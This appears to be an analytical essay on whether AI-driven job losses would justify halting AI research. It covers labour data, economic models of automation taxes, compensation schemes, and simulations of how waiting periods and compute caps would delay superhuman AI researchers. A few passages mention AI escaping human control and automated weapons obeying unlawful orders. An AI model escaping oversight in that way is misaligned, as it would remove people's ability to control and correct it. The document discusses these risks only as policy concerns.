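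If AI were driving people out of the labour force, the number who wanted a job but had stopped looking should rise. In November, the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 to 5.5 million. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* reports that 328,000 people had given up looking because they believed there was no work for them, down by 120,000. Mass displacement would also almost certainly push up first-time claims for unemployment benefit, which were at their lowest for more than 57 years.

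Some parts of the labour market are weaker. About 28 per cent of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, so newly displaced workers would join many people already struggling to find a job. Employment in finance, where AI can do much of the office work, was down by 129,000 from its peak in May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. But interest rates and mergers can also reduce employment in finance, and national totals can't separate these causes from AI.

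Esposito and Zhang examined records of jobs created and lost at US workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. Neither job creation nor job loss differed systematically between industries with high and low exposure to language models. They point out that their model predicts this result if firms adopt AI gradually, but that the result would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. It is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet caused large job losses, but poor evidence about what a much faster change would do.

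### Forecasts of mass loss and of gradual change

Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that he would bet against new jobs replacing all those lost. A report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs over ten years. Tawil presents both alongside forecasts of slower change. Neither man is a neutral forecaster, since Amodei's company sells the systems he describes and Sanders wants a pause.

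How much job losses raise unemployment depends on how long displaced workers take to find other work. Losing a hundred million jobs over ten years would displace about 6 per cent of the present labour force each year. Unemployment would rise by around 3 points if those workers needed six months to find other work, and by 6 points every year if they never found any. The period over which the jobs disappear, which Amodei puts at one to five years, matters just as much. If entry-level office jobs are a tenth of all jobs, losing half of them would eliminate 5 per cent of jobs. Unemployment would rise by half a point if this took five years and the search took six months, but by nearly 5 points if it took one year and most people needed a year to find work.

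The ADP records do not yet show losses at the pace Amodei described. The gap for young workers in exposed jobs widened by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace the gap would take about seven more years to reach 50 per cent, even if AI were the only cause, so losses would have to accelerate sharply for his forecast to come true.

History gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades to spread. Factories needed more than forty years to reorganise around electricity, and companies adopting AI today have to connect old computer systems, settle who is liable for mistakes and redesign jobs. Reliability is another obstacle. If an AI system is right 99 per cent of the time but nobody knows which answers are wrong, a firm may still have to check every answer.

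Tests of AI on realistic work give some support to each side. In a test OpenAI designed, experts compared work by its GPT-5.4 model with that of experienced professionals, on tasks that take a person about seven hours on average. They preferred the model's work or called it a tie 83 per cent of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take people several days, and the best system matched the human standard on only 4 per cent of them. Both results date from March 2026, and newer models are more capable. If scores on long projects rise as quickly as scores on shorter tasks did, the forecast of decades will seem much less reliable.

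The clearest early sign that jobs were disappearing would be employers moving from slower hiring to dismissals, which would raise claims for unemployment benefit. Better AI test results alone would not show that jobs were being lost. Another sign would be the employment gap spreading from people in their early twenties to experienced workers. Falling pay in exposed occupations would suggest that employers needed less of that labour, whereas a shortage of qualified young people would tend to push pay up. So far Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay. If jobs were disappearing quickly, the mix of occupations should also change unusually fast. A study reported in Money found that, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix had changed no more noticeably than during earlier waves of technology.

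Any of these signs could be misleading for a year or two. Esposito and Zhang warn that payroll statistics record job losses promptly but count work at new firms late, so they overstate displacement at first. The time displaced workers spend looking for a job would be more informative, because it rises only if new work is failing to absorb them.

An increase of one or two percentage points in unemployment over the next five years is quite plausible. If displaced workers took six months to find new jobs, a one-point increase would require AI to displace 2 per cent of workers a year, about six times the highest rate consistent with the ADP records today. A ten-point increase would require about thirty times that highest rate, and job searches that lasted a year. That could happen if AI systems soon became able to do whole jobs without supervision and firms adopted them almost at once. Such an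 increase is less likely than rapid progress in AI because it also depends on how quickly thousands of employers reorganise their work.

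## Whether mass job loss would justify a halt

If the ten-point rise in US unemployment happens, the rate will reach about 14 per cent, well above its peak of 10 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis. The case for a halt would then depend on whether a halt would keep people in work, and whether a less drastic measure would serve them as well.

Economists usually answer that governments should compensate the losers. If automation raises total output, the winners gain more than the losers lose, so a government can tax the winners, compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. In the earlier example, where output rises from 100 to 105 and total wages fall from 60 to 56.7, owners of capital gain 8.3 and workers lose 3.3. A transfer of 3.3 restores the workers' income and leaves the owners 5 better off. A halt would also prevent the workers' loss, but it would forgo the extra 5 of output.

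The US could probably afford to compensate workers even for very large job losses. Paying $30,000 a year to another 17 million unemployed Americans would cost about $510 billion, a little under 2 per cent of US output. If new AI models would have added half a percentage point to annual growth, a halt would reduce annual output by more than that within four years. This comparison leaves out the harm from higher taxes, but lost income alone still seems a weak reason for a halt.

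Governments often fail to compensate workers who lose their jobs. The United States has a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lose their jobs to imports. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites an estimate that payments under the programme rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings lost to trade. Officials have to certify that trade caused each job loss, which is expensive and subjective. It would be even harder to identify people harmed by AI, particularly young people whom employers never hired.

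The people who profit from automation may also live in another country. If an American model replaces junior analysts in London, Britain has to pay their benefits while losing their income tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) concludes that Britain can afford a retraining fund only to the extent that it taxes the profits from automation. It may not be able to tax much of them, because multinational companies can book their profits in countries with low taxes.

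### When slowing automation helps

If compensation falls short, governments have a reason to slow automation. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, machines take over some types of job and grow steadily cheaper, which pushes down wages in those jobs. Workers leave at a constant rate as they find openings elsewhere or learn new skills. Everyone ends up richer, but workers who haven't yet moved are poorer in the meantime, and a tax on the machines holds up their wages.

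Without the term for workers in other jobs, who gain from the machines, the best tax rate is

tax = (wages in the automated jobs ÷ spending on machines) × *g* × *e*.

Here *g* is how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person, and *e* is the percentage by which their wages fall when firms use 1 per cent more machines. If the workers' total wages are twice the spending on machines and both *g* and *e* are 0.2, the tax is 8 per cent. It falls to 2 per cent once so many workers have left that total wages are half the spending on machines.

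Lehr and Restrepo fitted their model to the automation of routine US jobs after 1985. Only 2.7 per cent of workers left those jobs each year, and at that rate half would still be there after 26 years. Their incomes fell by 12 per cent up to 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 per cent on the machines for ten years, then gradually phased out. This result holds only if governments can't direct aid specifically to displaced workers. If they could, the best tax would be zero.

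Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, arrive at a similar policy from a different assumption, that displaced workers cannot borrow enough. Someone who loses a $50,000 job and expects to earn $45,000 again in five years could get through the years in between with a loan. If no bank will lend to her, she has to cut her spending sharply, so a dollar is worth far more to her now than later. The firm that replaces her ignores this when it decides how soon to automate. Beraja and Zorzi therefore find that firms automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

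Their best tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero in year 25. It lengthens the half-life of automation, the time until half of the eventual change has happened, from 16 years to 22. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.8 per cent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. Wage supplements could help displaced workers as much, but they would cost about $20,000 for the average worker, and the total would far exceed the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

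In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2018) study lasting inequality between workers, which a tax on robots could reduce while it stayed in force. They assume that the government can tax the firms that new technology affects and can tax earnings progressively, but has no more precise policy tools. Even so, the best tax they find is small, between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. They also find that it may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows.

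Taxes of this size would do little against a technology that gets cheaper as quickly as AI. If the cost of automating a job falls by 3 per cent a year, a 10 per cent tax keeps the worker cheaper than the machine for about three more years. If the cost halves every year, the same tax gains seven weeks, and a five-year delay would require a tax of 3,100 per cent, which amounts to a ban. The published rates come from decades of slow automation, so they are a poor basis for policy in a sudden wave of job losses.

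*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) comes closest to that situation. In its model, a new technology might cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment, and some industries that have adopted it might be unable to go back. An industry should adopt the technology only if the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose the gain is 5 a year, a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening this year, and the industry has an even chance of being stuck with the technology afterwards. If being stuck would mean a loss of 300, the expected loss is 3 and the industry should adopt, but at 600 the expected loss is 6 and it should wait.

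Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. If people initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that any such disaster would have a 10 per cent chance of appearing each year, their estimate should fall to about 8 per cent after ten quiet years and 3 per cent after twenty. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should begin slowly and accelerate later. They don't say how long the delay should be in general, but in a simple numerical example, the best pace can be very slow. When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the damage grows with its abilities.

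This argument assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. That is doubtful for employment, because economists can hardly discover how many bookkeepers will find other work until some firms have replaced their bookkeepers. Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people learn about harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. A sensible compromise would be to let some regions or industries adopt AI early and watch what happens to their workers, and a halt on research would not help with that.

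### Slower adoption or slower research

These models mostly concern how quickly firms adopt a technology, whereas a halt would stop people from improving it. Lehr and Restrepo address this difference. Suppose a machine does for $99 a task that a person does for $100. A tax that keeps the person in work costs society $1. Slower technical progress also protects that person, but it makes every other machine more expensive too. If a machine that would have done a $100 task for $50 does it for $60 instead, society loses $10 on that task. Unlike slower progress, a tax also raises money that the government can give to workers.

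Lehr and Restrepo find that faster progress always makes society better off when the best taxes are in place. In their studies of routine jobs and of Chinese imports, they find no gain from slower progress even without such taxes. Costinot and Werning also conclude that technological progress is "always welcome", even though the taxes in their model are limited.

Supporters of a halt can draw one argument from Lehr and Restrepo's model, in which slower progress can help or hurt when governments leave technology untaxed. Faster progress is still good if displaced workers consume nearly as much as everyone else, if they move to new jobs quickly and if the technology improves slowly at first. A sudden wave of AI might meet none of these conditions. Slower progress would not necessarily be better in that case, but the results for routine jobs may not apply.

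The argument for a halt then depends on a government being able to stop research but unable to tax or restrict the use of AI. A halt requires a great deal of power, but it may still be easier than controlling use, because only a few companies train frontier models while millions of firms may use them.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society loses little by postponing adoption, partly because the technology keeps improving in the meantime. A halt on research would remove that advantage, but it would also limit the damage from a disaster, because a less capable technology does less harm in the model.

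*Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) gives another reason to restrict research as well as use. If governments banned AI from workplaces while laboratories went on improving it, the temptation to lift the ban would grow every year, and when it ended, firms would suddenly have far more capable systems to install. Workers would then face a worse shock than if firms had adopted each model as it came. This is a real weakness of a ban on use with a fixed end date, but a much smaller one for a tax that falls gradually, provided the tax is high enough to slow adoption at all.

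### Other ways to help workers

Governments have several alternatives, and they would reach different people.

| Measure | Who benefits | Main cost | When it starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | Part of their lost pay | Once they find work |
| Retention credit | People who already have a job | Payments for jobs that were safe anyway | Before the layoffs |
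| Income support | Anyone with little income, including people never hired | High and permanent if work doesn't return | Within weeks, where a payment system exists |
| Tax on AI use | Workers whom AI only just undercuts | Dearer services, slower adoption | Once collection works |
| Reserved occupations | People in those occupations | Lost savings, which grow as AI improves | Once the law is in force |
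| Halt on research | Workers whom existing AI can't replace | The benefits of newer models | Gradually, since firms go on adopting existing models |

Dario Amodei supports the first three. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and wants policy to buy time "by slowing down job loss". He would accept that such schemes are expensive and inefficient because he expects growth from AI to make up for it. His company, Anthropic, has an obvious interest in remedies that let it keep selling AI, though he also suggests funding income support through taxes on relevant companies.

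Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covers half, a worker who goes from $50,000 to $36,000 receives $7,000 a year. It encourages people to take a job quickly, but doesn't help anyone who can't find one. If jobs disappeared faster than firms created them, wage insurance would miss the workers in most trouble.

Retention credits, which reward employers for keeping staff, act sooner but waste a lot of money. A firm with 1,000 employees might plan to dismiss 50, but dismiss only 25 if it received a $5,000 credit for each person it kept. The government would then pay for 975 people to save 25 jobs, or $195,000 a job. As AI got cheaper, the credit would also have to rise to have the same effect.

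Income support is the only measure in the table that reaches everyone who loses out, and governments can deliver it quickly. In 2020 the US government began sending pandemic payments within about three weeks of passing the law. A payment limited to people out of work might be manageable, as the $510 billion example suggests, but paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost roughly $3.2 trillion, about a tenth of US output. Generous support may also weaken people's incentive to retrain. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) addresses this concern by combining short-term payments with longer-term retraining.

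The same paper contains an argument for taxing automation that doesn't depend on sympathy for the workers. Dismissed workers spend less, and the loss falls mostly on other firms. Suppose one of ten firms replaces a worker, which removes $20,000 of spending spread evenly over the ten. That firm loses $2,000 in sales and its rivals lose $18,000. An $18,000 tax would make the firm take the whole loss into account. This amount is right if nobody else makes up the missing spending. If the firm's owners spent the extra profit on other things, the right tax would be much lower.

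Existing taxes can encourage employers to replace people with machines. In an August 2026 essay, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates pointed out that an American employer pays payroll tax on a person's earnings but can usually write off a robot immediately as a business expense. Fortune (2026) reports that he proposes taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that a tax on automation can raise employment where machines displace people without raising productivity much, and that lower taxes on labour would also help. Removing tax incentives to replace people seems sensible however fast AI advances.

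Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe a possible token tax. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents, and the cloud provider that runs the model would check the token count. Each country would tax the AI used there, so Britain could tax the use of an American model. But to avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt sales between businesses. An accountancy firm that replaced its junior staff with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it used. The tax could raise money for displaced workers but would do little to stop firms from replacing them.

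In the same essay, Gates proposed "Human Reserved" jobs, which society would leave to people even if machines could do them. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports his view that retraining won't be enough once AI outperforms people at so much work. He compares the idea to nature reserves. According to ThePrint, he would reserve some jobs because losing them would disrupt the economy too much, and others because they have a human quality. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* gives childcare and jury service as his examples and reports that he puts the ceiling at 40 per cent of jobs.

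The journalist Mohamed Chebaro, writing in Arab News, calls the proposal to reserve some jobs for people bizarre because markets and competition don't work that way. He is right about jobs that firms can move abroad. If one country reserved bookkeeping for people, its companies could buy AI bookkeeping from another. But childcare and jury service have to be done locally. Laws already reserve some work, such as prescribing medicines, for licensed people, so the proposal could protect many local services, though at a rising price. If AI could do a $50,000 job for $5,000, reserving it would cost customers $45,000 a year.

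These measures have gaps, and no country has tried them against job losses on the scale assumed here. But income support and a tax on AI use would protect people's incomes whether existing or new models displaced them, while a halt can't prevent displacement by models that already exist. A halt is therefore not necessary to protect incomes unless governments prove unable or unwilling to pay.

### The loss of purpose

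Money may not replace what people get from work besides pay. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes Keynes's warning that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". Amodei considers the need for meaning more important than the need for income, and does not think policy can meet it directly.

How much purpose people would lose depends on which jobs disappear. O'Neill and colleagues cite studies in which the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying, partly because they were repetitive. But those studies used data from 2013, and language models can now write, design and program, which is work many people value for its own sake.

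One advantage of a halt over Gates's reserved jobs is that employers would still need people to do the work they couldn't automate. Someone in a reserved job would know that a machine could do the work as well for a fraction of the pay, and that the law was keeping the job open for her benefit. Some people would find that humiliating, but others wouldn't care, just as musicians still perform even though recordings are cheaper.

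A pause of a few years would only postpone the loss of purpose, and a permanent halt would require future generations to give up better medicine and shorter hours so that work stayed necessary. Many people would also be glad to work less. Retired people often live well without jobs, although they chose when to stop or at least expected it, and their neighbours don't think less of them. A society with time to prepare could probably give more people that kind of security. Loss of purpose is a good reason to avoid a sudden change, so it supports a slowdown much better than an open-ended halt.

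### The loss of bargaining power

Labour also gives citizens power. Workers can strike, governments rely largely on taxes on earnings, and rulers need soldiers and police willing to obey them. If machines did nearly all of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that economists describe in countries that depend on oil or minerals.

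Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison and give a formula, from work by Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink as the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5 and *α* is 40 per cent, the government could raise at most 46 per cent of output by taxing labour. If *α* rises to 90 per cent, the maximum falls below 10 per cent. The government would then depend on the owners of AI for most of its money.

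Redistribution can make this problem worse. When a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government for income and the government depends on the companies for revenue. People would have enough to live on but very little power to make the government keep paying. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early is better than waiting, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the taxes.

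The oil comparison is less conclusive than Irwin and colleagues suggest. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of the last two. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries keep their political influence without working, because they vote. Defenders of the argument can reply that Norwegians and pensioners live in societies that still need most adults to work, and that no country has tested democracy without that need. Votes are also less reliable protection if rulers no longer need people to enforce their orders. Amodei warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful commands that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

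If people permanently lost the power to make demands, the case for a halt would be considerably stronger than if they lost only income. A government can repay lost wages later, but people who have lost that power can't use it to win it back. Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for caution applies most strongly to irreversible harm like this. Compensation, the cheapest alternative to a halt, also wouldn't replace the lost power.

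But the argument supports a halt only in narrower circumstances. Unemployment of 14 per cent would leave most adults in work, and they could still strike and pay taxes. Citizens would lose their leverage only if AI and robots could replace nearly everyone, including soldiers and police, which is much less likely in the next few years than a painful rise in unemployment. A halt would have to begin before that point, because afterwards citizens might be too weak to demand one. Its benefits would last only if the halt were permanent or if people used the time to secure their position by other means.

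Those other means include keeping people in command of weapons and giving every citizen a share in the companies that own AI, which could be done through universal capital accounts. Amodei proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and other legal controls. A halt would add less protection if such measures were in place. If governments refused to adopt them while AI came close to replacing all human labour, a pause until they did would be easier to defend than any halt based on unemployment figures.

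### Calls for a halt on grounds of jobs

Few people have demanded a halt to AI research because of job losses alone. The 2023 open letter and the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* mention human work but chiefly address the loss of control. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, lists job losses among AI's harms, but it wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models mainly because they might escape human control.

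Senator Bernie Sanders gives employment more weight. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on building new data centres, partly because of the threat to workers. But in August 2026, when he told the AI companies to pause, he cited risks to safety and security. A moratorium on new data centres would not by itself halt research, since companies could keep training models in the centres they already have.

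Sterri and Skjelbred want to use anger over job losses to obtain a ban that they favour for another reason. They start from Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne's argument that humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive, and that AI accidents could persuade the public to support one. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would do this. People who profit from AI could dismiss a small accident as a fault that engineers can fix, a very large one might come too late, and there might be no warning at all. Job losses are harder to explain away, and they would also bring in trade unions, and perhaps small businesses, which can organise across borders better than a small group of safety researchers.

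The plan works only if the losses come as a shock. If jobs disappear gradually, Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, and governments to calm them with small concessions. They therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use and a universal basic income.

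Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan is "ethically dubious", but defend it on the grounds that society generally allows firms to replace workers with machines. That defence is weak, because a firm that automates usually wants to save money and harms its workers as a side effect, whereas the plan requires workers to suffer enough to revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred also concede that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, make international agreement harder and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Any of these might increase the danger that the ban is meant to remove. The need for secrecy is another problem, since workers would hardly trust campaigners whose allies had helped put them out of work.

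Another objection is that AI may become dangerous before it causes enough job loss to start a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop paying for better models unless companies can sell the present ones, so automation should come first. This is plausible, but investors have so far paid for models well before customers saved money by using them.

Even if the plan brought about a halt, that would not show that job losses justify one. If Sterri and Skjelbred learned that AI posed no threat to human survival, they would lose their reason for the ban, however many people were out of work. Someone who wants a halt for the sake of workers should oppose their plan, because it increases workers' losses and blocks the measures that would help workers soonest. The plan would also make it harder to tell whether a halt was necessary. If campaigners had kept governments from trying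 income support or a tax on AI use, the misery that followed could not show that only a halt would have prevented it.

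## How much time a halt or a slowdown would buy

A pause helps alignment researchers or displaced workers only if it delays more capable AI, and that delay can be much shorter or longer than the pause. A company that postpones a large training run for six weeks may reach the next dangerous level of ability only a few days late. A rule that makes the company wait two months before using each new model may delay it by four months. The reasons are easiest to see if we first assume that every company and country complies fully.

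### What each measure stops

AI progress depends on several inputs. Chips supply the compute for training models and running experiments. Algorithms, the methods by which models learn, determine how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Data includes text people wrote and, increasingly, material other models generated. Human researchers decide what to try. AI labour is the work existing models do to develop their successors, such as writing code.

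Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that a measure can slow AI development only by reducing an input or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. For example, a company might give up an efficient model design because people can't read the reasoning of models built that way. Most proposals would reduce inputs, but they differ in which ones.

| Measure | Large training runs | Experiments and new data | Human researchers | AI labour |
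|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continues |
| Cap on research compute | Shrink | Shrink | Continue, with fewer chips | Shrinks |
| Waiting period | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continues, with older models |
| Capability threshold | Continue up to the threshold | Continue | Continue | Continues, with models below the threshold |
| Full halt | Stop | Stop | Stop work on capabilities | Stops |

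A ban on large training runs leaves most of the inputs to AI progress in place. Researchers could use the idle chips for smaller experiments, find better algorithms and prepare more data, then train a better model when the ban ended. A full halt stops all work on capabilities inside the laboratories but doesn't close the factories that make chips.

### A six-month halt

Suppose the best AI systems can do tasks that take a person 20 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. Without a halt, six months would bring one and a half doublings, and the systems would be doing 57-hour tasks, about 2.8 times as long. With a six-month halt, they would still be doing 20-hour tasks. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give slower rates, with capabilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates,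 a six-month halt would prevent a 1.8-fold increase in software development capabilities and a 2.3-fold increase in cybersecurity capabilities.

If every input stopped and work then resumed at the old pace, the lag would stay at six months. A year after the halt began, the systems would be doing 57-hour tasks instead of 160-hour ones. The gap in hours would have grown, but each level of ability would still arrive six months late. For people who need time to write laws or study models, those six months matter more than the 2.8-fold difference in task length.

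Chips that accumulate during a halt, known as an overhang, could shorten the lag it causes. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from more chips and half from better algorithms and data, and that chip makers keep delivering during the halt. When it ends, companies can start training runs as large as they would have reached without it. Once those runs finish, only the lag from missed research remains, leaving the frontier three months behind and lower by a factor of 1.7. If researchers also spent the halt thinking up ideas to test later, the lag would be shorter still.

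Overhang is unlikely to erase the gain entirely, though some opponents of a pause claim it would. All the inputs would have to build up during the halt as fast as they normally grow, including the results of experiments that nobody was allowed to run. Even if that happened, some time would be gained, because a system that would have appeared in the second month of a six-month halt could not appear before the seventh. The halt would lose time only if the companies later got ahead of where they would have been without it, perhaps because the interruption had frightened governments into a race.

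Overhang is a bigger problem for when the extra time comes than for how much there is. If six months of progress happen in two months, people have more time before a dangerous system exists but less time to react as systems approach that point. Anyone who expects to learn most from studying nearly dangerous models, as Bostrom does, has good reason to dislike that tradeoff.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), predicts that a halt of months might delay superintelligence by many years, the opposite of an overhang. It argues that only growing investment and Moore's law drive AI forward. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause would probably scare off investors, and restarting would be difficult. Progress would then rely on Moore's law alone. Because of this delay, wolajacy opposes a pause, considering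 it worse never to build superintelligence than to accept a moderate existential risk, though supporters of a long halt might welcome the delay.

The two predictions are hard to combine, because chips pile up only if somebody keeps buying them. A short pause with a known end date would probably give investors little reason to leave, so some overhang seems more likely. An open-ended halt would give companies much less reason to keep buying chips they could not use for training, which makes wolajacy's prediction more plausible.

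### How a waiting period works

A waiting period lets companies keep training models but restricts how they use them. Under Amodei's proposal, which Lifland quotes in full, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later ones. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one way to run such a rule. A developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact contents of a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). For the next 10 days, a period that might later rise to 90, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model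 that was already causing damage. The wait might need to grow over time because faults that involve memory, long tasks or groups of agents take longer to appear.

The developer may keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but decided against it because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission interrupted training, and because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, creating an overhang.

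Research continues during the wait as well, with the best model that has already completed its own. How much the company loses depends on how far that model lags behind the newest one. Let *L* be progress so far, measured in months of progress at the starting pace, and let *w* be the wait in months. If each 12 months' worth of progress yields models that double the speed of research, then

d*L*/d*t* = 2^(*L*(*t* − *w*)/12).

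The right side is the speed of research, which depends on the models the company had *w* months ago. The table shows how many months pass before the company has trained a model that can speed up research by various multiples.

| Speed of research that the newest model would allow | No wait | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the starting speed | 8.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 4 times | 13.0 months | 15.3 months |
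| 8 times | 15.1 months | 18.5 months |

These numbers are invented, and this equation, like the earlier one for software progress, cannot hold for long. But they illustrate how the same wait can cause a longer delay as progress speeds up. The two-month wait delays the first milestone by little more than one month and the last by more than three. Early on, a two-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one. When progress is faster, a model of that age is much further behind, and each late model also delays the next.

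The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast can accept a waiting period that they expect to slow progress very little. The same rule would slow progress most if an intelligence explosion did begin. It may also let the public use some models before the company's own researchers can, which would give the rest of society longer to respond.

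### The estimates of December 2026

On 1 December, the day after Amodei published his proposal, Lifland estimated its effect with the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. The simulation tracks two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best people at AI research and fully automates it, and a top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest simulation to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

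| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | |

Lifland gives one range for waits of 60 to 90 days, so the split between the lower two rows is approximate. His figures are medians, and the simulation also produced much shorter and much longer delays. He calls it generous to assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The delay would be shorter if companies could use small improvements immediately.

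The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from simulations by the same group and would share any mistake in them. Superintelligence is also the more distant milestone, so one would expect a somewhat longer delay, given the pattern in the previous table.

Häggström, who considers Anthropic's 14-day wait grossly inadequate, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits would total 84 days. The simulated delay is less than half of that, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait and lose only the newest model's advantage over it. The proposal is therefore, if anything, weaker than he suggests.

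In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed waiting period would not gain that much time. They seem to be right about a wait of 60 to 90 days, although an agency could lengthen it. Lifland thinks the proposal is promising but wants a longer waiting period for the same reason.

The value of a few months also depends on how soon the milestones would otherwise arrive. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. If one would otherwise arrive in December 2027, a two-month delay adds about a sixth to the time left as of January 2027. That would help a team already testing a defence, but it is too short to write a treaty.

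The third column of the table matters most for the argument about job loss. If nearly all office work were automated three and a half to five months later, people would keep their jobs a few months longer. But someone who needs six months to find a new job would still be looking when the delay ended, and so would everyone else who had lost the same kind of job.

### Caps on research compute

Larsen and Dean, who also write for the AI Futures Project, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. They count experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training, and running models that help with any of these. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for such research and another 2 per cent to serve customers whose conversations it then uses for training, for a total of 66 per cent.

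A cap of 15 per cent would leave that company with less than a quarter of its former research compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they think the situation is urgent.

A large loss of compute sets AI progress back by a fairly small amount, because each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. If the cap takes away three-quarters of the company's research compute, but its stock of chips triples every year, then after 16 months it has as much research compute as it had before. From then on, its research compute grows at the old rate, 16 months behind. Its human researchers keep working throughout, so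 the delay to the frontier could well be shorter.

A cap would free compute for other uses. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a 20 per cent limit, the share of compute that serves customers rises from about a fifth to about a half. Customers would then have more AI to use, probably at a lower price, and some would use it to replace staff. A cap could therefore slow an intelligence explosion while speeding up the displacement of workers by existing models. People who want a slowdown to protect jobs have reason to examine this proposal closely before supporting it.

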